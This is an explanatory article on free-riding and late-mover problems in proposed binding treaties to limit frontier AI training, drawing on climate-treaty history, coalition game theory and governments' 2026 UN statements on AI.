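# Free-Riding and Late-Mover Problems in Binding International Agreements on AI

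## What are the free-riding and late-mover problems?

Free-riding and late-mover problems arise when states try to agree to limit a harmful or dangerous activity. A free rider is a state that benefits from other states' restraint without doing its share. A late mover is a state that is still building up an industry when other states propose to limit that industry. Negotiators have faced both problems in treaties on the ozone layer and the climate, and would face them again in any treaty that restricted the development of dangerous artificial intelligence.

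Proposals for such a treaty mostly concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals that researchers and campaigners had published since 2023. The dangers these proposals address include cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, and a loss of human control over AI. Researchers doubt that national laws are enough, because the harms would cross borders and competing states may neglect safety. Checking who complies would also probably take several governments, because the supply chain for AI hardware is global.

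### What an agreement on AI might limit

Most of these proposals start from computing power, or "compute". Training an AI model on data takes a vast number of arithmetic steps called floating-point operations, or FLOP. A compute threshold is a number of training operations above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, puts general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP into a category of "systemic risk". A machine performing a billion billion operations every second would take about 116 days to perform that many.

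Proposed treaties generally set lower compute thresholds than national laws have. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggest 10^21 FLOP, Robert Trager and co-authors 10^24, and the campaign group PauseAI 10^25. The imaginary machine above would finish 10^21 operations in 17 minutes, so a treaty with that threshold would cover far more developers than one set at 10^25. Some proposals add further tiers. Tolga Bilge's draft would allow training above 10^23 FLOP only in a joint international laboratory and forbid it altogether above 2.5 × 10^25.

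Compute is a proxy for danger because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, but this is an empirical pattern that could fail to hold. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold becomes weaker every year. An agreement might therefore also restrict certain research, such as work on methods that would let developers reach a dangerous capability with compute below the threshold. It might also restrict sales of specialised chips, which are easier to track than ideas because they are physical goods from a few suppliers.

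### What makes an agreement binding

Most international texts on AI so far are not binding, including the OECD and UNESCO recommendations and the declarations from the AI safety summits at Bletchley and Seoul. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by Villalobos and Maas, places the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, among the first binding instruments. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no limit on AI training.

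The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* describes a treaty as a written instrument by which states intend to create legal rights and duties, whether they call it a convention, a protocol or an agreement. Governments often choose the word "declaration" because they do not intend to create such duties.

A state usually becomes a party to a treaty, meaning a state that has agreed to be bound by it, in stages. Its representative first signs the text. Most large treaties then require ratification, which is the state's formal consent. Signature does not yet commit the state to the treaty's terms, but the state must in the meantime refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The gap between signature and ratification gives a government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. Even after a state ratifies, the treaty may not be in force. The commentary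 on the UN Watercourses Convention's *Article 36* compares a treaty to a contract, in force only for states that have consented, and points out that consent alone does not bring it into force. Many treaties take effect only after a fixed number of ratifications, and some also require ratification by particular kinds of state. A treaty on AI could, for example, take effect only once the states that host the largest developers have ratified it, so that nobody has to stop before those states do.

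Once a treaty enters into force, its parties must carry it out in good faith and cannot use their domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. States codified these rules in 1969 in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (official British text: Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980). The convention also limits what "binding" means. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented. Under Article 52, a treaty is void if one side procured it by the unlawful threat or use of force. Many treaties also contain a withdrawal clause. Where a treaty has none, a party may still withdraw on at least twelve months' notice if the other parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

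No government stands above the states to change this. Nordhaus observes in *Climate Change* that no legal mechanism lets a disinterested majority of countries make the rest share the burden of a global problem. An assembly of states cannot impose obligations on a state that declines to sign, whereas a national parliament can tax a citizen who voted against the tax. The economist Scott Barrett writes in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that participation is voluntary even after ratification, because a state may choose not to comply and others may be unable to force it. The International Court of Justice can put pressure on a state, but no institution can enforce compliance for the good of all.

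The other parties' one general remedy for a serious breach is to suspend the treaty in whole or in part. This works well enough for a trade deal, where each side can withdraw the concessions it granted. It is awkward for a treaty against a shared danger, because the parties would be responding to one state's forbidden training run by permitting their own. Such an agreement therefore has to be largely self-enforcing, meaning that each party must find it worthwhile to join and comply with no outside power to compel it.

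### Public goods and free riders

Economists trace free-riding to the kind of good a treaty provides. A public good is one that a person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to keep anyone from using. A 2009 review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* gives the standard example of a lighthouse, which guides every ship, including those whose owners paid nothing towards it. A global public good benefits people in all or most countries. Examples are a stable climate and a lower risk of a worldwide disaster caused by AI. If several states stop training a system that might escape control, people in the states that did nothing are also safer.

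To illustrate the incentive, suppose there are ten states. If any one of them exercises restraint, it loses 3 units, and every state, itself included, gains 1.

| What the states do | Result for a state that restrains itself | Result for a state that does not |
|---|---|---|
| All ten restrain themselves | 7 | – |
| Nine do, one does not | 6 | 9 |
| None does | – | 0 |

Every state prefers the first row to the last. Yet whatever the others do, each state gains 2 units by dropping its own restraint, since it saves 3 and loses only 1. If all ten do this, they end up with nothing. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) describes the same problem in climate policy, where countries have an incentive to rely on the emission cuts of others because most of the damage from any one country's emissions falls abroad. Formal models of coalitions address how large a group can hold together despite this incentive.

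A state can free-ride on a treaty from inside it as well as from outside. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a climate treaty must attract participation, secure compliance, and do both while requiring substantial cuts. A state can therefore free-ride by staying out, by joining and failing to comply, or by joining on terms that don't require substantial cuts. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which required industrial countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 5 percent on average in 2008–12, provides an example of each.

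The simplest way to free-ride is to stay out of the agreement. The United States never ratified Kyoto, and its emissions in 2005 were 16 percent above the 1990 level, whereas its Kyoto target would have been 7 percent below that level. The equivalent for an AI treaty would be a state that hosts large developers, declines to join, and benefits from the lower risk while its firms continue developing AI.

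A state can also join on weak terms. Kyoto allowed Russia to emit as much as in its base year, but Russia's economy had shrunk so much since then that its emissions in 2005 were already almost 29 percent lower. The treaty was binding but required nothing of Russia, and it left Russia with spare entitlements, known as "hot air". Sometimes all parties join on weak terms. The 1992 UN climate convention, Kyoto's parent treaty, had nearly every country as a party and, in Barrett's account, a perfect record of compliance, but it did not require anyone to cut emissions. Barrett argues that when negotiators seek a text that every state will accept, free-riding takes the form of every party doing too little. An AI treaty might well attract many signatories but have the same weakness if its compute threshold were so high that no planned training run would reach it.

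The remaining form of free-riding is cheating, in which a state accepts a real obligation and then breaks it. Canada ratified Kyoto with a target of 6 percent below its 1990 emissions. By 2005 its emissions were 30 percent above the target, and its government had given up on meeting it. Canada did this openly, but a state that broke a limit on AI training would more likely try to hide the run or split it among several data centres.

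The forms affect one another. After the United States announced that it would not ratify, Canada and Japan worried that industry would move there, and they weakened the treaty's terms by insisting on generous credit for the carbon their forests absorb before they would ratify. Leaving and cheating are also close substitutes, because a state that can withdraw on notice has less need to cheat. Barrett concludes that a treaty able to deter states from staying out will also deter cheating, since a penalty harsh enough for a complete defection is more than enough for a partial one. This holds as long as other parties notice the breach. Smokestacks and fuel sales leave traces in national statistics, but it is much less clear how visible a training run would be, so for AI, cheating may deserve more attention than it receives in this argument.

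A related problem is leakage, in which a restricted activity moves to places where the restriction does not apply. If some countries tax carbon, steelmaking becomes relatively cheaper elsewhere and emissions there rise. If some countries cap AI training runs, a developer could rent a data centre in a country that does not. A free rider may simply carry on as it did before the treaty, whereas leakage means that the treaty causes the activity to grow outside it. Leakage makes free-riding more tempting, because a state that stays out gains an industry as well as the safety the treaty provides.

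### The late-mover problem

Some states that refuse a limit are not free riders. Barrett notes that a country may contribute to a problem and have no interest in solving it, and it would be odd to accuse that country of free riding on a benefit it does not value. A late mover, by contrast, may share the worry about the danger and be willing to give something up, but still object that the limit's timing suits other states.

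To a state that is behind, a limit seems to deny it the means that others used to get ahead. In climate negotiations, poorer countries have argued that rich ones built their industries on coal and oil before anyone proposed a cap. Barrett writes that China, India and other developing countries joined the Kyoto Protocol only because it did not require them to reduce their emissions.

A compute threshold could provoke the same objection, even though the limit would be identical for everyone. Suppose a treaty forbids training above 10^25 FLOP from the day it enters into force. A leader, the state ahead in the race, may have completed several larger runs by then, and it would keep the models, the experienced engineers and the customers. Under Article 28 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the ban would not apply to those earlier runs unless the parties agreed otherwise. A laggard,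 the state behind, would lose the chance to do runs of that size at all. The parties could reduce this disadvantage by also restricting the use of existing models, but then the leader would have much more to lose by signing.

The leading country may fear being overtaken while an agreement restricts it. An exemption for late movers would give their developers extra years to catch up and possibly pull ahead. American reluctance over Kyoto came partly from a milder version of this concern, that carbon-intensive industry would move to countries without caps. A government that regards its lead in AI as a matter of national security would be risking more than the loss of industry, because a country with much stronger AI than its neighbours might gain power over them in a way that a country burning more coal does not.

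Because of these fears, the leader and the late mover want different treaty terms. A uniform limit preserves the leader's advantage, which the late mover resents, while a more lenient limit for late movers shrinks that advantage. Terms acceptable to both exist only if each fears unrestrained development more than it dislikes its position under the treaty. Late movers are hard to tell from free riders in practice, since both will complain that the limit is unfair to them. Offering extra time or help can provide a clue, because it might satisfy a genuine late mover, whereas a free rider would accept the help and still leave restraint to others.

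### Four devices, and where the evidence comes from

Environmental negotiators have tried four main tools with reluctant states. Differentiated obligations give groups of states different duties, or the same duty at different levels or dates. Developing countries often get a grace period of extra years. Side payments offer a state money, technology or another benefit in return for joining or complying. The counterpart in AI proposals is benefit sharing, which means access to models, computing power, skills or revenue. Non-party trade measures are bans, tariffs or export controls that parties apply to trade with states outside the treaty. Review cycles commit the parties to reassess the evidence on a fixed schedule and revise their obligations, so that a weak first agreement can become stronger.

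No treaty has yet limited frontier AI, so evidence on these devices has to come from other fields, and environmental treaties provide the most. Barrett cited close to 200 multilateral ones by the end of the 1990s. Many of them deal with public goods, commit governments to restraining private industries, and include both rich and industrialising states. They have also run long enough to show results, which differ between treaties. A review of *Why Cooperate?* summarises Barrett's comparison of the two best-known cases. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, threatened trade sanctions against states that stayed out or failed to comply once enough others had signed, while the Kyoto Protocol's limits covered only 38 wealthy countries and left more than 150 others without any. The comparison with AI is imperfect, not least because states may expect a military advantage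 from AI that they never expected from producing refrigerant gas.

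## Which states resist limits on AI, and why?

Most governments set out a position on AI at the United Nations in September 2026, during the General Assembly's annual leaders' speeches. According to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), 135 leaders raised concerns about AI that week, compared with three in 2017. The speeches are weak evidence of how a government would act in a negotiation, since they are not binding and no leader was responding to a draft treaty with a compute threshold. But the leaders did give reasons for their positions, and a treaty's designers need to know them because an offer of computing power might win over a government that wants to catch up but would do little to persuade one that thinks the danger is imaginary.

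Most of the states that spoke against limits have little frontier AI. The exception is the United States, which leads the field and whose government rejects all global controls.

### States that put development first

Nigeria gave the bluntest refusal. Vice President Kashim Shettima, reading President Bola Tinubu's statement, told the Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) also quotes Shettima's concession that people could use AI "to wage war". The statement set that danger against AI's uses in health care, education and farming.

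Estimates of what developing countries could gain from AI vary widely. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reports the World Bank as saying that AI could give them a century's worth of development in a decade if they close their gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. The International Monetary Fund estimates that sub-Saharan Africa would gain about 4 percent over ten years. Neither gain obviously depends on training the world's largest models. Nigeria hosts no frontier developer, so a limit on the biggest training runs would do it little direct harm. Its government may be more worried that a treaty would make foreign models more expensive or delay their arrival, or that the limits would later be extended to smaller systems.

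India's position is closer to that of a pure late mover. The country's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, claimed "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" by developing its own models and using them according to its own priorities. A government can make that claim without denying that AI is dangerous.

How much a treaty would restrict India's plans depends on the compute threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. A fairly small model with 7 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, would need about 4 × 10^22 floating-point operations (FLOP). This is about forty times the threshold Miotti and Wasil suggest, so a treaty with their threshold would cover almost any national model India might want. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would allow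 Indian developers to do training runs more than 200 times larger.

Argentina objects on principle. President Javier Milei argued that government control over AI innovation gives some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". He promised not to regulate preemptively, to limit the liability of companies operating with AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), and to offer tax incentives. Offering Argentina more time or money would not address this objection. The policy could also encourage leakage. If other countries capped training, developers might well move to a country with those terms, provided they could get chips and electricity there.

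Richer states also want to build their own AI. According to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), President Emmanuel Macron of France told the UN General Assembly that every region should develop its own computing power and language models, and that France intended to take part in the race for frontier AI. Macron also wants the capacity to audit those models independently, and in November sponsored a declaration on AI safety. France is therefore a late mover that also advocates oversight, and its support for any cap would presumably depend on whether French developers had already reached it.

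### States that want access and a say in the rules

A larger group of governments accepts that AI may need limits but fears that others will write them. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council on 23 September that his country took seriously the calls to "pace", or deliberately slow, the development of frontier AI. But he added that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", in which a few countries or companies control access to the technology. The worry is reasonable, because a cap on new training runs would force everyone else to rent the leaders' existing models.

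Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, skills training and affordable access. The Democratic Republic of Congo also wants a part in writing the standards. Its foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries could not be reduced to "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", Dunya News reported. Prime Minister Judith Suminwa Tuluka backed a proposed fund for building AI capacity and linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals, including cobalt. South Africa's foreign minister similarly linked minerals to an African role in the rules. The minerals could give both governments something to bargain with, which most countries without an AI industry lack.

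Barbados wants stricter control of frontier developers. Prime Minister Mia Mottley told the Assembly that AI needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". At a summit on AI safety that Barbados and the UN hosted in Bridgetown in November, an interviewer asked Mottley whether an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. According to allAfrica (2026), she said yes to both and wanted the kill switch written into the terms of sale.

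These governments look easier to win over than Nigeria's or Argentina's, because they have said what they want in exchange. It is less clear what they would give in return. None of them has a frontier developer to restrain, so they would mostly be promising not to host training runs that other countries forbid. That promise would help by reducing the number of places where the training could move. Keeping it requires little of these states now, but they would be tempted to break it later.

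Membership figures support the complaint about exclusion. *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in September 2024 by an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General, compared membership of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. The seven were the OECD and G20 principles of 2019, the drafting group for the Council of Europe convention, ministerial statements by the Global Partnership on AI and the G7, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Seven countries were party to all of them, and 118 countries, mostly in the global South, were party to none.

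"Party" is a loose word here, because most of the seven were non-binding declarations or principles. The count also left out the UN's own work, such as the UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics, so it does not mean that 118 countries had no part in AI governance. In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance that July had never before joined any discussion on AI. The two figures measure different things, so they do not show a trend.

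### The United States and China

In a speech to the General Assembly on 22 September, President Donald Trump dismissed international regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme" and said the United States would have no part in it. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he argued against stifling something that would be "bigger than the industrial revolution", and argued that the United States would keep its lead while watching the technology through its Department of Justice. Trump has also called concern about AI risk a "hoax".

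The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, was more measured at the Security Council the next day. He said worries about control were no reason to pause development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that he also offered allies and partners a share in the benefits of the technology, and he did not ask for restraint in return. If other states can get American technology without accepting limits, they have less reason to accept proposals that tie access to limits.

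The American statements mix two motives that call for different responses. If the government really thinks the danger is a hoax, it does not value what a treaty would provide, and better evidence might change its mind. If it mainly wants to protect a lead, better evidence might not be enough, because it could believe in the danger and still be more afraid of being overtaken. The heads of the largest American AI companies do not share their government's view. At the same Security Council meeting, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that poorly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and building systems to verify what frontier models can do. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards and faster incident reporting, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting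 calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

An American refusal would matter more than that of any state discussed so far. Frontier AI is far more concentrated than the activity in simple examples of free-riding, where states have equal weight and one absentee among ten reduces the others' benefit by a tenth. If one country hosted six-tenths of the dangerous activity, perfect restraint everywhere else would still leave that share in place, and some of the rest might move there. The largest potential holdout from an AI treaty may therefore be the leading country. The measures that environmental negotiators designed for poorer late movers would not obviously help, because a country that is already ahead has no use for a grace period.

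China is close behind the United States in AI and well ahead of every other country, but its government takes the opposite position on international institutions. At the Security Council in September, it called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework.

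China has also sponsored its own organisation. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body headquartered in the city. The founding members include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) calls the agreement a treaty, which makes it unusual among recent AI initiatives. The organisation's stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair" (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026), but none of them limits what members may build.

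Supporting an institution commits a government to much less than accepting a cap does, and China's statements so far are about institutions. China may have strong reasons to keep building. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said in September that China associates missing the industrial revolution with more than a century of humiliation and unequal treaties, and does not intend to miss this one (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). This is an outsider's reading, but it describes a late mover's grievance in a country that has nearly caught up.

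The US and Chinese governments may find it easier to talk directly than through the UN. Garekar mentions early efforts to set up a US–China dialogue on AI safety, and Trump objected to a global scheme, not necessarily to a deal between two countries. Such talks would have to continue despite considerable mistrust, including American accusations that Chinese companies have copied American models.

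### What is on the table

Two governments have raised the idea of a UN treaty on AI in general. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, urged countries in September to move faster towards a UN convention. Balakrishnan asked countries to explore a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards", and perhaps an institution with some of the functions of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A framework convention sets out principles and creates institutions, and usually leaves detailed obligations to later agreements. The model is the 1992 climate convention, which required no emission cuts. Balakrishnan does not expect a halt to AI development. He says it is too late for one, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies.

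Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September. The Finnish president's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), counted 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch, and Singapore joined that week. The signatories want mandatory testing of frontier models before release, independent evaluation and common standards. They also want to explore an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Garekar's description of this as a call for binding oversight fairly reflects what they want, but the appeal itself does not bind them. Most of the named supporters, such as Iceland, Estonia and Latvia, would also have few frontier models to submit for testing.

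Macron launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Its first signatories were six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms, and the signatories agreed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to shared alerts about serious incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA considers the text too weak. It contains no deadlines and no common limit on risk. By the Bridgetown summit two weeks later, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders as signatories.

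The United States and China did not sign in Paris, but American companies did. A company's signature cannot commit its government, and a company can drop a voluntary promise when a competitor pulls ahead. Macron has suggested making market access conditional on agreeing to the principles. That would give companies a commercial reason to sign, but it would not make the principles more demanding.

At a summit in Bridgetown on 23 November, UN Secretary-General Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wants independent and credible oversight. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and basic transparency, with support so that every country can put them into practice. Participants at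 the summit also proposed regional pools of AI chips to guarantee countries a basic level of computing power. The deadline puts some pressure on governments, but the Secretary-General cannot impose it, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, for a similar purpose. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The G20 is small enough to negotiate in and includes both the United States and China. But it decides by consensus, so Burnham would need to win over an American government that had rejected global controls two months before his proposal.

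The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the forum with the widest membership. It first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, where a new scientific panel on AI presented its preliminary report (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*). It will meet again in New York in May 2027. The Dialogue lets every government hear the same evidence and state its view, but it does not negotiate obligations.

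| Initiative | Binding on states in December 2026? | Would it limit frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Its founding agreement is a treaty | No limit among its stated aims |
| UN Global Dialogue | No | No, it is a forum for discussion |
| UN convention on AI (Türkiye, Singapore) | No, still an idea | Depends on the text |
| Finnish and Norwegian appeal | No | Seeks mandatory testing before release |
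| Paris Call | No | Sets no common limit |
| UN risk-management framework (Guterres) | No, a request to states | Seeks shared safeguards and oversight |
| Manchester Compact | No, a British proposal | Seeks human control and independent checks |

The Council of Europe convention remains the main binding text on AI, and it doesn't limit training. So no treaty requires any state to stop or cap the development of a frontier model.

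### The autonomous weapons talks

Governments have come closest to negotiating a binding limit on AI in the talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. They have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. On 21 November 2026 the convention's review conference ended in Geneva without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

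Most participating governments argued that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states led the push for a binding protocol, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument. But the parties decide by consensus, so a few opponents can block a mandate. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law was enough. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, says Russia blocked formal negotiations. Russia had signed the agreement on China's AI organisation four months earlier, so joining an AI body is a poor guide to whether a state will accept binding limits.

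The opposition here came from major military powers, whose stated reasons had little to do with poverty or catching up. Russia had argued in an earlier paper that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Negotiators can offer a poor country money or time, but it is harder to think of what would compensate a military power for going without a weapon it expects its rivals to have.

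The supporters could leave the convention and write a treaty among themselves, as other governments did for landmines in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. For now the states have settled on a compromise in which a group of government experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will decide only after that whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

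## Why do voluntary treaties tend to be small or weak?

States that want to limit AI could write a treaty among themselves and leave it open for others to join, as supporters of the landmine ban did. Since the early 1990s, economists have modelled how many countries would join such a treaty if each acted only in its own interest. Most of these models predict wide membership only when countries have little to gain from cooperating or when the treaty requires little of them.

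### Joining first, acting second

The standard model has two stages. First, each country decides whether to join the treaty, correctly anticipating how everyone will behave afterwards. Then the members jointly choose what is best for them as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself.

A coalition is stable if no member would do better by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would do better by joining (external stability). *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) traces these conditions to a 1983 study of price cartels. Cartels face a similar problem because a firm outside the cartel benefits from the high price without limiting its own sales.

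In the simplest version, N identical countries each either act or do nothing. Acting costs a country c and gives a benefit b to every country, itself included. Because b is less than c, no country acts alone. If k countries join and all of them act, each gets kb − c, so the members act only when k is at least c/b. With fewer members the treaty has no effect. The stable coalition is the smallest whole number at or above c/b. (If c/b is itself a whole number, that many members would only break even, and Barrett's version takes the next number up.)

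Suppose there are 100 countries, and each one that acts gives every country a benefit (b) of 1 at a cost to itself (c) of 4.5. Four members would not act, because each would get a benefit of only 4. With five members, each gains 5 − 4.5 = 0.5 by acting together. None of the five would leave, because the other four would then stop acting and the leaver would lose its 0.5. A sixth country would not join, because it gets 5 as an outsider and would get only 6 − 4.5 = 1.5 as a member. The treaty therefore stops at five members, although every country would gain 95.5 if all 100 acted.

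If acting costs 79.5 instead, the same reasoning gives a treaty with 80 members.

| | c = 4.5 | c = 79.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the stable coalition | 5 | 80 |
| Gain for each member | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gain for each outsider | 5 | 80 |
| Gain for each country if all 100 acted | 95.5 | 20.5 |
| Share of the possible total gain achieved | 5% | 80% |

Large coalitions therefore form where full cooperation would add least. When restraint requires a large sacrifice relative to its benefit, members need almost every country to join just to break even, so each knows that leaving would end the treaty. When the sacrifice is small, a few countries can benefit from restraint on their own, and the rest can rely on them. The 80-member treaty produces more total benefit than the five-member one, but nearly all of it goes to the 20 outsiders.

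Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1997, revised 1998) proves that the number of countries that can sustain full cooperation falls as the total gain from cooperation rises. For some problems, even three countries are too many. If b is 1 and c is 149, a treaty could sustain full cooperation among 150 countries, but each would gain only 1.

Nobody has measured b and c for restraint in AI, and the countries involved are far from identical. But the model is less discouraging if very few countries matter. Two countries that both gain by acting together can always sustain a treaty in this model, because it would end if either left. If only the United States and China could train frontier models, free-riding of this kind would not stop them from agreeing. A state might still refuse for other reasons. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025)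 points out that a country would not want to join if it was confident of winning the race, valued victory highly and thought a catastrophe unlikely.

### Why members cannot simply threaten to stop

A treaty under which each country acts only as long as all 100 do would not stop countries from leaving. It would work if the others really stopped acting when one left, but they would not. If one country left in the example with a cost of 4.5, the remaining 99 would each gain 94.5 by carrying on and nothing by stopping. They would therefore carry on, and the country thinking of leaving knows this.

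Repeated dealings do not solve this. Game theorists have shown that when players meet repeatedly, the fear of retaliation can sustain cooperation among any number of them. Barrett adds the condition that the punishing countries must not prefer to forgive. After a breach, the others suspend their restraint for a period while the offender restrains itself alone to make amends. Each of the others then gets b, the benefit from one country's restraint. If they forgave at once, each would get Nb − c, the benefit from all N countries' restraint minus the cost of its own. The threat is therefore believable only if b is at least Nb − c, which means that N can be no more than 1 + c/b. When b is 1, that again gives five countries if c is 4.5 and 80 if it is 79.5. With 100 countries and a cost of 4.5, each punisher would get 1 by punishing and 95.5 by forgiving.

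*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) models agreements as both a membership game and a repeated game. In both, when many countries share the resource, an agreement can do little to improve on what would happen if they didn't cooperate.

These results hold even when countries keep their promises. In the 1990s the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally keep their treaties without the threat of sanctions. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that compliance is high because most treaties demand little. Barrett's two-stage model assumes that every member keeps its word, but the coalition is still small because the other countries never join.

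*On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) suggests that compliance may be harder to secure than participation. Members do less if a country stays out, but if a member cheats, the others carry on as agreed until they notice. That could take a long time for a hidden training run, and closer monitoring is costly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that might agree to restrain AI development. Each joins only if cooperation, minus the cost of monitoring, is better for it than racing. In the paper's worked example, monitoring that could uncover a secret project in less than about 18 months on average would cost more than the agreement was worth. Even if an agreement passes that test, both countries might still race and miss a deal that would suit both.

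### When each further step costs more

A country can usually choose how much to restrain itself. Each further step tends to require a larger sacrifice, since a government will give up its least valuable projects first. To model this, suppose that a country loses cx²/2 by undertaking x units of restraint, and that this restraint gives every country a benefit of bx. The limit on membership then follows in four steps.

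1. A country on its own restrains itself until the next unit costs as much as it brings home, which happens at x = b/c.
2. A coalition of m countries counts the benefit to all its members, so each of them does m times as much, or mb/c.
3. If one member leaves, it drops from m times b/c to one, and each of the m − 1 others drops by one. Total restraint falls by 2(m − 1) times b/c, which costs the leaver 2(m − 1) times b²/c in lost benefit.
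4. The leaver's own costs fall by (m² − 1)/2 times b²/c. Staying is worthwhile if the lost benefit is at least as large as this saving. Dividing both by (m − 1) leaves m + 1 ≤ 4, so m can be at most 3.

| Members before one leaves | Benefit the leaver loses | Cost the leaver saves | Does it stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | Indifferent |
| 4 | 6 | 7.5 | No |
| 10 | 18 | 49.5 | No |

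The amounts in the table are multiples of b²/c. Harstad finds the same limit of three and notes that b and c cancel out, so greater danger or easier restraint would not enlarge the coalition. A coalition of two is also stable, because the third member is indifferent between joining and staying out.

A three-member treaty achieves very little when there are many countries. With 100 countries, total restraint is 100b/c without a treaty and 106b/c with one. It would be 10,000b/c if all 100 cooperated fully.

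### How far the prediction survives

Economists have argued about the limit of three ever since. It depends on the assumption that members and outsiders choose their effort at the same time. In Barrett's 1994 paper, members could choose first, and some stable coalitions were much larger. Outsiders respond to the members' effort by doing less themselves. Members foresee this and reduce their own effort a little, which makes membership less burdensome.

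Effrosyni Diamantoudi and Eftichios Sartzetakis disputed in 2006 that coalitions could be that large. According to Grabisch and colleagues, the two found that with quadratic benefits and costs, a treaty would have at most four members, however many countries there were. Part of the disagreement is about how to turn a model of emission cuts into a model of emissions, since a country cannot cut more than it emits. In *The Stackelberg vs. Nash-Cournot Folk-theorem in International Environmental Agreements*, Finus, Furini and Rohrer (2024) proved for a general public-good model that coalitions are larger when members move first. But a larger coalition may still not achieve much.

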